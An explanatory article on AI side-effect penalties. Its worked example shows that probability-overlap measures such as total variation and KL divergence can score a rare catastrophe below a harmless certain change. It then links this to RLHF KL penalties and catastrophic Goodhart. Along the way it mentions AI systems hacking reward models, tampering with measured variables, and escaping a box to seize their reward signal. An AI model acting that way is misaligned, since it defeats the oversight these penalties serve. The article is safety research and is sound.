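# Side-effect penalties based on probability overlap, and why they can miss rare catastrophes

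## What a side-effect penalty is and what it compares

A side-effect penalty, or impact penalty, is a number that designers subtract from the score an AI system earns for doing its task. A side effect is a change to the world that the agent (the system that chooses and carries out actions) causes but its task did not call for. The penalty should grow with how much the system changes the rest of the world, so that a system maximising its score has a reason to leave alone whatever its task does not require it to change. The idea is attractive because designers would not have to write down everything people value, but change is difficult to measure. Some proposals measure only how far an action shifts the probabilities of future outcomes, and ignore how different those outcomes are from one another. Under such a proposal, the penalty for a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing billions of people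 can be smaller than the penalty for repainting a wall with certainty.

The usual illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot must move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Subtracting points for broken vases would not protect the room's electrical sockets or walls, and the designer could not list everything a robot might damage. Because the reward depends only on the box, the robot will accept major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the box. Amodei and colleagues also expected such damage to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people want and disruption tends to move the world away from that state.

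An irreversible change is not a side effect if the task requires it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A robot crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a little longer, but making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would therefore prevent the robot from making an omelette even if its designer wanted one. A penalty would allow it if the task reward were large enough to outweigh the penalty.

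Current systems have the problem in a mild form. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. In a typical case, the user asks the model to send Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to a colleague, but two emails have that subject, and the model picks one and sends it. The benchmark records whether a change was authorised and whether outsiders could see it, but not how bad the consequences were. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a penalty on favours that harmed an absent team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the overall rate at which agents granted favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters knew which harm to penalise, whereas a general side-effect penalty has to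 work on harms that no one listed.

### The form of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's overall score as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the ordinary task score, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight relative to the task score. The penalty was designed for systems much more powerful than office assistants. The goal "filter spam in this account" is compatible with shutting down the whole internet, and "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing the patient and all her cells. Designers could prohibit such outcomes one by one, but the list would have to grow with the system's power. Penalizing impact in general was meant to replace that list.

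The task score u must be bounded, with a maximum that the agent can easily come close to. Otherwise a large enough gain in u would outweigh any value of R. Armstrong's earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, gives the example of an AI that earns credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and none after that.

A commenter on the post explained what bounding u achieves. If u ranges from 0 to 1 and the agent can always do nothing without penalty, then any action with μR above 1 scores below zero, so doing nothing is better. If μ is 10, no action with R above 0.1 is worth taking. Choosing μ is a separate and hard problem. But bounding u helps prevent a catastrophic action only if R is large for that action.

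### The baseline

R measures a difference, so it needs something to compare with. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) split the design problem into a default world (the baseline), a measure of the difference from it, and a model that predicts what the agent's actions will do.

The simplest option is to compare the world with its state when the agent started, but this works badly. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent judged against that state would resist every source of change, including nature and other people. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy environment in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state has a reason to take the dish away before the customer eats it.

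Armstrong and Levinstein instead compared the future with the AI to the future in which the AI never came on. Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, credited their paper with introducing this kind of comparison. Nobody knows the future, so the agent compares two probability distributions. A "world" means one complete way events could go, and a distribution assigns each world a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The agent forms one distribution on the assumption that it is on (call that event X) and another on the assumption that it is off (¬X). R is some measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

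The second distribution needs a definite meaning because, in practice, the designers will switch the machine on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined sending the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas interrupts it. X is almost certain, but the forecast given ¬X still makes sense because it depends on what would follow from the interruption, not on how likely the interruption is. They acknowledged unresolved problems, such as that people who found that the machine hadn't started would probably just try again, so the world "without" the AI would soon contain it.

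Much of the later work uses as its baseline an AI that is present and does nothing, rather than one that was never switched on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, noted that the two differ slightly, since an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. The inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Once the agent has collected the reward, it has a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

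Designers can remove that incentive by asking, at each step, what would happen if the agent did nothing from that moment on. But stopping is sometimes dangerous. A robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely go limp, and Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an AI driving on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning in toy environments but a much less clear one in the real world.

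These disputes over which two forecasts R should compare are unresolved. Whichever baseline the designers choose, R still has to express the difference between the forecasts as a number.

### Coarse-graining

A side-effect penalty can't distinguish small effects from large ones by comparing exact worlds. Any act moves particles, those particles move others, and the disturbance spreads. The distribution of worlds with the AI running therefore has no exact world in common with the distribution with the AI off, whether the AI conquers the planet or makes one paperclip. The reference article *low impact* explains that if every action incurs the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which action the agent picks.

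Armstrong and Levinstein dealt with this by coarse-graining, which means treating all worlds that agree on a chosen list of variables as the same world. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each world w has a list of values V_w, with continuous quantities sorted into bins. Two worlds v and w are in the same cell exactly when V_v = V_w. The penalty then compares P(V_w | X) with P(V_w | ¬X), the probabilities of a cell with the AI on and with it off. These can be close even though the exact worlds never match.

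The proposal calls for millions of variables, if not billions. Just thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion cells. The hope was that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. Their definitions don't need to be perfect. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can simply mean the signal on a particular wire, because in a world with no stock exchange the wire would carry something else, and that world would fall in a different cell. Variables tied too closely to the AI itself have to be left out. Its own electricity consumption would immediately reveal its presence, though the surrounding county's might not.

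This can go wrong in several ways. Armstrong's post acknowledged that an AI might tamper with the measurements, or that one cell might group worlds that people would find very different. An AI that had already taken over could set every variable to its baseline value, so Armstrong and Levinstein described coarse-graining as a way to catch the AI before it begins making sweeping changes. *Low impact* adds the worry that the penalty itself could motivate a takeover, because an agent might spread across galaxies to keep everything in its expected state.

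Choosing large-scale variables also doesn't ensure that they are the important ones. Naiff and Goel recount a case in which an AI's actions very slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, that effect would be far larger than killing every human. Someone has to decide which variables matter, and that decision reintroduces human values. Even with a good list of variables, sorting worlds into cells determines only whether two worlds count as different, not how different they are, so a world with a repainted wall and a world with billions dead would both simply be in different cells from the present world.

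### Why only predictable effects count

Coarse-graining does not remove chaos, because small disturbances can grow until they affect the large variables. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrated this with an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of an extremely close election. He votes for Alice rather than Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by his vote. In hindsight, the breakfast changed who governs, but they argued that it should still count as low impact because many other small things could have changed the result of such a close race. R compares forecasts made beforehand, when nobody could have predicted how the apricots would affect his vote. If Alice's chance was about 50% with biscuits, it was also about 50% with apricots. If the AI knew that apricots would win Alice the vote, its forecast would instead move from about 50% with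 biscuits to near certainty with apricots.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies that the AI estimate each probability first and subtract afterwards, because the order affects the result. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of a hundred stretches of coast, and switching on the AI will unpredictably change which one. The AI puts the chance for each stretch at 1% whether it is on or off, so subtracting one estimate from the other gives zero everywhere. If the AI instead estimated the gap between what will actually happen in the two cases, it would get a large number, because it knows that the hurricane will land somewhere else.

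*Low impact* objects that comparing forecasts confuses the world with someone's knowledge of it, and asks whether an agent may release poison as long as it can't tell who will be hurt. This is partly answered by including a variable such as a country's death rate, because the agent's forecast of that rate rises when it expects more deaths, even if it can't tell who will die. The objection still holds if none of the variables measures the harm, or if the agent fails to predict it.

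Better prediction creates a different problem, because an agent that can trace more consequences of ordinary actions can be penalised for more of them. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the AI's limited foresight helpful, since it keeps accidental effects out of R while R still captures deliberate ones. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an AI that only has to answer yes or no to a mathematical question, but foresees its answer leading, through a proof and some new physics, to a new energy technology. Even answering "yes" would then carry a heavy penalty. Lindner and colleagues expected this effect to push agents more strongly towards doing nothing as they become more capable. They did not think weaker prediction was the solution, because an agent needs to foresee side effects to avoid them.

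### The wall-and-catastrophe example

Even with an agreed baseline and list of variables, we still need a way to judge how large a side effect is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the value of the future with no agent deployed as the line between benefit and harm. They observe that a robot that knocks over a vase falls below this line but has hardly caused a catastrophe, so a definition of catastrophe must also account for the degree of harm.

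A small example with invented numbers can test whether a given R has one. An AI can finish its task by action A or action B. Both earn the same task score u, so the choice depends only on R. Coarse-graining leaves three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Harm | Probability under the baseline | Probability under action A | Probability under action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | about 0.98 | about 0 | 0.979 |
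| A wall gets a new coat of paint | 1 | about 0.02 | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Billions of people die | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |

If the AI does nothing, there is a 2% chance that someone repaints the wall and a one-in-a-trillion chance that an unrelated disaster kills billions. Action A makes the repainting almost certain and leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. Action B leaves the chance of repainting unchanged but raises the chance of disaster to about one in a thousand, which lowers the chance that neither event happens by the same amount.

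In the harm column, one unit is the harm of the repainted wall. The third outcome kills several billion people, so a harm of 10¹⁰ treats each death as only a few times worse than the repainted wall. If anything, the example understates how much worse the third outcome is.

Any sensible measure of impact should rank B as far worse than A, because B carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of billions of deaths, while A only results in a painted wall. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, asked that such a measure have no edge cases in which a "low impact" action could destroy a great deal of value. A measure that permits B fails this requirement. He also asked that it not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. Treating A as high impact would be a false alarm, since a good deal of useful work changes the colour of a wall.

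## Comparing probabilities alone

The simplest way to score actions A and B is to compare their probabilities with the baseline's and ignore the harms. An overlap measure compares the probability of every cell (a group of worlds that coarse-graining treats as the same world) under the action and under the baseline, and gives a small number when the two lists nearly match. Several of the penalties that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed work this way. The standard versions penalise A, which repaints a wall, far more heavily than B, which carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of billions of deaths. There are still good reasons to leave harm out.

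### The case for leaving harm out

An overlap measure does not need a list of human values. The designers choose the variables that sort worlds into cells, but they do not have to say which cells are better or by how much. A penalty weighted by harm would need a harm estimate for every cell, including cells for events nobody has thought of, and an error in one estimate could cause the penalty to miss the disaster the designers most wanted to prevent.

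Some researchers doubt that a useful measure can avoid values. Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that it probably can't, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. In the forum thread *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor worried most that value-free measures would mainly respond to heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. They thought a coarser description of the world might help. Designers would still have to choose the variables, but that is much less demanding than scoring every outcome.

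Ignoring the size of a change can also make a penalty harder to cheat. In the discussion below *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a reply defending the proposal compares the variables to security cameras. If one camera stops working while the rest show an empty building, a guard should not average the reports and relax. Similarly, two worlds might have the same Dow Jones average, air pressure and volume of London sewage, but different amounts of metal in the upper atmosphere. The reply argues that they should count as just as different as two worlds that differ on every variable. Otherwise an AI could hide one alarming reading among a million normal ones. The reply also proposes using the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI could not take over the world and escape the penalty by tidying up afterwards. Another commenter objected that the world will look very different in a hundred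 million years simply because people used the AI, and suggested giving later deviations less weight.

Overlap measures also work well in chaotic environments. Most existing penalties compare one predicted course of events with another. In a chaotic environment the two soon diverge whatever the agent does, so Lindner and colleagues expected such penalties to fall on ordinary actions like moving around. A penalty heavy enough to prevent real damage would then stop the agent from acting at all, because a hurricane that the agent caused would be penalized no differently from a harmless change in the weather. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing probabilities instead, averaging over every disturbance that does not come from the agent. They called this a promising direction and knew of no one who had implemented it.

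A commenter on Armstrong's post gave a simple model of why this works. Suppose a hurricane forms exactly when an odd number of a million small events occur, one of which is a sneeze. If even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze. Another commenter replied that the sneeze would matter to a forecaster who had some information about every other event. It would, but the effect shrinks exponentially with the number of events the forecaster can't predict perfectly. If the forecaster is 90% sure about each of 100 other events and certain of the rest, the sneeze shifts the chance of a hurricane by 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion.

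### A guarantee from total variation distance

The strongest argument for an overlap measure is a guarantee about harm, which comes from total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over the cells w, this is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|.

The total variation distance between P and Q is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no cell is possible under both. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, where an event is any group of cells. The first penalty in Armstrong's 2012 post, ∫|P₁ − P₀|, is twice this distance.

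Total variation also measures how easily an observer could tell whether the AI had acted. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the AI acts, and an observer who sees only the outcome has to guess whether it did. The observer's best guess is right with probability ½(1 + TV), which is no better than chance when TV is zero.

Now let h(w) be the harm in cell w, and suppose that harm is never below 0 or above some maximum M. The expected extra harm from an action with distribution P, compared with a baseline Q, is then

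Σ h(w) (P(w) − Q(w)) ≤ M × TV(P, Q).

Only cells that become more probable can add expected harm. Their increases in probability sum to the total variation distance, and no cell has a harm above M, so the added expected harm is at most M times the distance. Armstrong and Levinstein do not give this bound, but it follows directly from the definition. Because it holds for every assignment of harms up to M, designers can limit the added expected harm by keeping the distance small enough. They don't have to define harm and need to know only how bad the worst outcome could be.

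### Largest difference and KL divergence

Armstrong and Levinstein's own penalty, their equation 2, takes the single cell whose probability changes most:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

As before, V_w is the list of variable values in world w, X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. Armstrong and Levinstein pictured the limits on these probabilities as a box in a space with a huge number of dimensions. The world without the AI lies inside the box, and the AI has to stay inside it too. They hoped the whole box would lie within the safe region. They also noted that "softer" versions of the maximum might work.

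The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a common measure in statistics, and developers also use it as a penalty when they train language models. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log (P(w) / Q(w)).

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. *Measuring Distribution Distances* (Fuge, 2025) explains that KL(P‖Q) becomes large when P gives substantial probability to an outcome that Q makes very improbable, while an outcome that is possible only under Q adds nothing. If P allows an outcome that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite.

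Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL divergence because it would be infinite however little the AI did. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI came on, so worlds with the AI off have probability 1 in the forecast given ¬X and probability 0 in the forecast given X. Coarse-graining removes this problem if the variables do not record the AI's presence and every cell is possible in both forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein also mentioned bounded Bregman divergences as alternatives, but left open whether these would work. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Fuge describes, compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

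In a 2012 post, Armstrong suggested a related idea, measuring how much extra information you would need to describe the future with the AI if you already knew the future without it. Armstrong also found a flaw in this measure. The shortest description of the future with the AI might be its source code and the fact that it was switched on, which could be short even if the AI transformed the world.

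### The scores for the two actions

In the wall-and-catastrophe example, action A moves a probability of 0.98 from "nothing changes" to "a wall gets a new coat of paint". The probabilities of the three outcomes change by 0.98, 0.98 and 0, and half the sum of these changes gives a total variation distance of 0.98. Action B moves a probability of 0.001 from "nothing changes" to "billions of people die", so its total variation distance is 0.001. An observer guessing whether the AI had acted would be right 99% of the time for A and 50.05% of the time for B.

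The repainting becomes 50 times more probable under A, which gives a KL divergence of log 50, or about 3.9 using natural logarithms. Under B, the catastrophe becomes a billion times more probable. The logarithm of a billion is about 20.7, but the formula multiplies it by the catastrophe's probability of 0.001. After a small correction for the reduced chance that nothing changes, the KL divergence for B is about 0.02.

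| Measure | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Largest difference in any cell | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| KL(action‖baseline) | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| KL(baseline‖action) | very large | 0.001 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.64 | 0.00035 |
| Expected extra harm | 0.98 | 10,000,000 |

The expected extra harm from B is about ten million times that from A, yet A scores higher on every measure in the table. Reversing the order of the KL divergence makes the comparison worse. An unpainted wall is likely under the baseline and almost impossible under A, and A's score grows without limit as the chance of an unpainted wall under A approaches zero. In the original order, the KL divergence depends only logarithmically on the catastrophe's baseline probability. That probability would have to be about 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰ for B to score as high as A.

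Changing μ, the weight on the penalty, cannot correct the ranking, because μ multiplies both penalties equally. Suppose completing the task is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and R is the total variation distance. If μ is 10, A scores 1 − 9.8 = −8.8 and B scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The AI therefore chooses B over both A and doing nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting μ at a very high value, where the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warned that this might be unsafe, because a million small steps could have no effect and the next could skip the safe range. This example has no safe range. B becomes better than doing nothing once μ falls below 1,000, so the first action the designers would see is the one that risks billions of lives. A becomes better than doing nothing only when μ falls to about 1.02, and B still scores higher then.

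### Relabelling the outcomes

All these measures fail because they use only the probabilities of the outcomes and ignore what the outcomes are. If we replaced "billions of people die" with "a feather lands on the windowsill" and left every probability unchanged, B would carry a 0.1% chance of a feather landing on the windowsill, but its total variation distance would still be 0.001 and its KL divergence would still be about 0.02.

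In general, let σ be any reshuffling of the outcomes, applied to both distributions. An overlap measure D satisfies

D(P∘σ, Q∘σ) = D(P, Q).

This argument, which Armstrong and Levinstein do not make, shows that a different formula of the same kind would not fix the problem. Some overlap measures do rank B above A, for instance by reacting strongly to any outcome that becomes much more probable than before, but they give the feather the same high score as the deaths. Any measure that uses only probabilities must treat the two the same, so it either misses the catastrophe or gives the feather a high score too.

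Adding more variables doesn't help either. The deaths of billions would change almost every variable on the list, from sewage volumes to stock prices, while a coat of paint might change one. But the penalty can't use the number of changed variables as a rough guide to size, because the argument about security cameras requires a single changed variable to make two worlds as different as they can be. A million alarming readings therefore count no more than one, although the requirement does prevent an AI from hiding one alarming reading among a million normal ones.

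Comparing only the shapes of the distributions loses even more information. Armstrong and Levinstein considered describing each forecast by its mean, variance and peaks, on the theory that a powerful AI would make the future unusually predictable. They acknowledged that an AI might highly optimise the world for its goal while leaving the forecast's shape much the same. In the example, suppose that after some action billions die with probability 0.98, the wall gets new paint with probability 0.02, and nothing changes with probability 10⁻¹². These are the baseline's three probabilities in a different order, so a comparison of only the number and height of the peaks would show no impact.

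### A limit strict enough to stop B

The guarantee from total variation distance still holds, so designers could set a hard limit, t, on an action's distance from the baseline and forbid every action that exceeds it. If the worst outcome has a harm of 10¹⁰, an action at the limit could add as much as 10¹⁰ × t in expected harm. To keep that below 1, the harm of one repainted wall, t has to be below 10⁻¹⁰. B's distance is ten million times this limit, so the rule forbids it.

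The rule also forbids A, which exceeds the limit by a factor of almost ten billion. The AI could raise the chance that someone repaints the wall only from 2% to 2.00000001%. A limit on KL divergence would also forbid A, because the limit would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and A scores 3.9. No compromise is useful, because a limit that allows A must be at least 0.98, which would also allow a 98% chance of killing billions.

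The guarantee is so restrictive because it assumes that all the probability an action moves goes to the worst outcome. That is true of B, for which the bound and the actual expected harm are both about ten million. For A, the bound is 9.8 billion, but the actual expected harm is 0.98. The total variation distance doesn't distinguish these cases, so a designer who relies on it has to treat every action as if it were like B.

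Such a strict limit could still suit an AI that can do its work without changing the outside world. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* described an AI in a well-insulated box, with a penalty that covers only what happens outside the box in the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except one register, which holds the AI's answer. They read the answer only after the hour is over. Honest work would hardly change the forecast for the outside world during that hour, but an escape probably would. Another commenter asked whether the penalty added anything to a short time horizon, a limit on output and the destruction of the computer. The reply was that it would discourage the AI from breaking out to seize control of its own reward signal. But the penalty does not cover what happens after the operators read the answer, and the commenter who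 proposed the setup accepted that the AI could give a malicious answer.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a more general way to combine a strict penalty with useful work. Designers can't list every harm, but they usually know what they want the AI to achieve, so they can exempt that effect from the penalty. If the AI's job is to send a message O, the penalty compares the worlds with the AI on and off given that the same message goes out:

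R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

A backup system that sends random messages makes O possible even when the AI is off. The penalty then covers every way the AI might affect the world except through the content of the message, which could still be very dangerous.

They also considered exempting success from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and the designers might later announce that it outperformed all the others. A random choice would lead to the same announcement one time in a thousand. The penalty compares only worlds where the announcement occurs, with the AI on and with it off, so the AI isn't penalized for making success much more likely.

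Exempting the repainting in this way would reduce A's penalty to zero. But the designers would have to know in advance that the wall might need paint, and every harmless side effect they had not named would remain forbidden. Conditioning on success can also make the penalty miss a catastrophe. In the example, billions die only in worlds where the wall is not repainted. If the penalty compares only worlds with a repainted wall, it leaves out all the deaths, and B also scores zero.

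### Two further faults in the largest-difference penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote that R, unlike the task score, has no upper bound, so it penalizes the AI more the more impact it has. But their equation 2 is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. Total variation distance has the same limit.

The ceiling is a problem because harmless actions can also score close to it. A, which is certain to repaint a wall, scores 0.98, and an action that was certain to kill billions would score almost exactly 1, only about 2% more. A value of μ large enough to stop the catastrophe will therefore usually stop the repainting too. If finishing the task is worth 1, the AI will repaint the wall only if μ is below about 1.02, and will refuse the certain catastrophe only if μ is above 1. Even if designers found a value in that narrow range, B would still pass, because its penalty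 is only about 0.001.

Equation 2 also gives very low scores to large changes that are spread over many cells. Suppose the baseline gives equal probability to N cells, and the AI's action moves the world into one of N other cells, each equally likely. The action rules out every outcome that was possible under the baseline. Yet each cell's probability changes by only 1/N, so R is 1/N. The total variation distance for the same change is 1, its maximum.

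This matters because the proposal calls for millions of variables, and each new one can split the existing cells into smaller pieces. The reply that introduced the security cameras also recommended including many chaotic quantities, which a small disturbance would change unpredictably. Suppose the designers add thirty yes-or-no variables that behave like fair coin tosses whatever the AI does, such as whether the last digit of some weather reading is even. Each original cell splits into about a billion equally likely pieces, and A's score falls from 0.98 to about 10⁻⁹. With forty such variables, even an action certain to kill billions would score about 10⁻¹², well below the limit of 10⁻¹⁰ that was strict enough to stop B. Adding variables to constrain the AI can therefore weaken the penalty.

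Taking the largest difference over groups of cells, rather than single cells, removes this second fault. The resulting measure, total variation distance, still gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 0.001, however many coin tosses the list includes.

### Undetectability

Another proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein gives a different result in the example. They began with a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If no surviving evidence could tell us whether this person existed, their impact was probably very small. By the same reasoning, an AI has low impact if later evidence would not reveal whether it was ever switched on.

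A perfect reasoner with complete data about the future might always find some trace of the AI, so they measured how much data the reasoner would need. Take all the facts about the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on, and draw a random sample g^ρ containing a proportion ρ of them. Let b stand for background information from before the AI came on. Their equation 3 defines R as the smallest ρ for which the expected value of

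P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)

is greater than 10, or for which the expected value of the inverse ratio is. An AI that transformed the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough to expose it. As written, then, R is larger when the AI is harder to detect, and a penalty would have to reverse it.

Suppose that the expectation in the example is over the futures that follow if the AI acts, and that one record shows whether the wall has new paint and another shows whether billions have died. A sample that misses the relevant record provides no evidence, so its ratio is 1. A sample that includes it gives an expected ratio of 50 for A and about a million for B, because B makes the deaths a billion times more probable and they occur one time in a thousand. The overall expected ratio passes 10 when the sample covers about 18% of all the facts for A, but only about 0.0009%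 for B. In reality, billions of deaths would leave traces in many records, so B would be even easier to detect. Once the designers had reversed the scale, this measure would correctly penalise B more heavily than A.

B gets this result mainly because the catastrophe was so improbable under the baseline. Suppose instead that the baseline chance was one in 10,000 and the action raised it to one in 1,000. The expected extra harm would still be about nine million, but the expected ratio would be only about 1.01 even with all the data, so the AI would count as undetectable. A feather whose chance of landing on the windowsill rose from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 would give the same expected ratio, about a million, as the deaths of billions. The measure responds strongly to how many times more probable an outcome becomes, and a ratio cap limits that same factor directly. The number of traces an outcome leaves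 adds some information about its physical extent, but none about how bad it is.

### The history of the objection

It is unclear who first objected that a penalty on probabilities alone would permit rare catastrophes. Armstrong's 2012 post does not mention this problem. Armstrong was concerned that coarse-graining might sort worlds into the wrong cells, but B gets a low penalty even when the worlds are sorted correctly.

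The debate in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* was mainly about other dangers. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the chaotic effects of its own existence. Others expected it to find loopholes in the list of variables, or thought that someone who knew whether the AI had switched on could blackmail it. These objections concern what a clever AI might do to reduce its penalty, but B requires no cleverness because its penalty is low from the start.

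The 2015 paper comes closest to the objection when it warns that two forecasts might be formally similar even though one describes a world the AI has optimised for its own goal. Both concerns arise from ignoring what the outcomes are, but the paper's example is a world the AI has successfully reshaped, not a small chance of disaster. The paper also proposes checking how much the AI's presence changes the expected value of a large set of goals. This avoids the fault, although the paper does not present it as a remedy for rare catastrophes.

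Few people examined these formulas closely in the years that followed. Barnett, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2019, found that very little published work had built on the idea in its first five years. His survey, meant to be fairly comprehensive, covered only four papers, including Armstrong's original article. Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, announced the finished paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site. The announcement received one comment, about an example in which two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid. By then, researchers were starting to develop penalties based on which states or goals an agent could still reach, so the comparison of probabilities remained a proposal.

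Lindner and colleagues later stated the objection more generally. They wrote that some side effects are worse than others, and that the formula measuring deviation from the baseline has to distinguish them. They imagined an AI running a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless gas. Changing the weight of the penalty would not help, because a heavy penalty would shut the plant down and a lighter one could still favour the toxic reaction. Their paper recommends comparing probabilities to deal with chaos, but does not mention that a divergence between two distributions can't distinguish severe side effects from mild ones.

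Naiff and Goel avoided the problem when they put Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables into mathematical form. They represented the state of the world as a list of numbers Φ(s) and the baseline as another list Φᵇ, and gave as an example of a penalty the expected size of the largest gap between them:

E[ ‖Φ(s) − Φᵇ‖_∞ ].

Unlike an overlap measure, this formula takes the size of a change into account. If one of the numbers is the size of the human population, a fall of several billion produces a far larger gap than a fall of one, and even a 0.1% chance of the larger fall adds millions to the average. Naiff and Goel presented the formula as a version of the original proposal and did not mention this difference.

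## The same weakness in the training of language models

The comparison of possible futures remained a proposal, but developers of language models routinely subtract a KL divergence from a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that trains on its scores for long enough can end up writing nonsense that scores well. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

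score = r − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the distribution of answers from the model in training, π₀ is the distribution from the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026.

The formula has the same form as U = u − μR, with the starting model as the baseline. But π and π₀ are distributions over text, so the KL penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes, not how much the world does. The penalty is large if the model switches from English to French, even if its answers have the same effects as before. If one in a thousand of the scripts it writes has an added line that deletes a company's records, the penalty is very small. Developers use the penalty to keep the model's answers close to the kind of text on which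 the reward model is accurate, not to measure side effects.

The arithmetic is the same in both settings, though. In the wall-and-catastrophe example, action B had a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats (the unit for KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms). The limit in an experiment described below was 10 nats for a whole conversation. Within that limit, a model could give a particular answer more than a third of the time even if the starting model would give it only once in a trillion attempts.

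### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined when a KL penalty fails to protect against a reward model's errors. They wrote the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which formally means that e^(sx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Financial returns are one example.

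Their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any limit ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P whose mean is above M and whose divergence KL(P‖Q) is below ε.

The proof constructs P by moving a small amount of probability onto extreme outcomes, so that the total probability of exceeding a very high reward t rises to c/t, where c is the gain we want. Each outcome above t is worth more than t, so this adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/Pr_Q(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises, while the gain stays at least about c.

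Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, and c is 10. Moving 1% of the probability to rewards above t = 1,000 raises the mean by about 15 and adds 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Moving only 0.001% to rewards above t = 1,000,000 raises the mean by the same amount and adds only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a reward above x were e^(−x) instead, which is light-tailed, either change would raise the mean by about 10 and add about 10 nats. Another theorem in the paper confirms that with light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in reward.

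Kwa and colleagues extended the construction to language models, which add one piece of text at a time and get a reward that depends only on the finished answer. If heavy-tailed errors dominate the measured reward and true value is light-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than it. They called this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of training disappears. The theorem does not show that the resulting model would harm anyone.

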